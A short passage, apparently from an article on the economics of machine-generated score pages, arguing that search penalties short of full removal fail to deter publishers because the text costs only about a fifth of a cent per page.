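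Partial enforcement is weak because the pages cost so little to produce. At the price Slocum's team paid, about a fifth of a cent per document, the text for 900 score pages costs $1.80. Selling one nine-dollar report covers that five times over, before the cost of hosting and a domain. A site that lost 90 percent of its visitors to a penalty would still have a reason to publish the pages, but a site removed from search results altogether might not.
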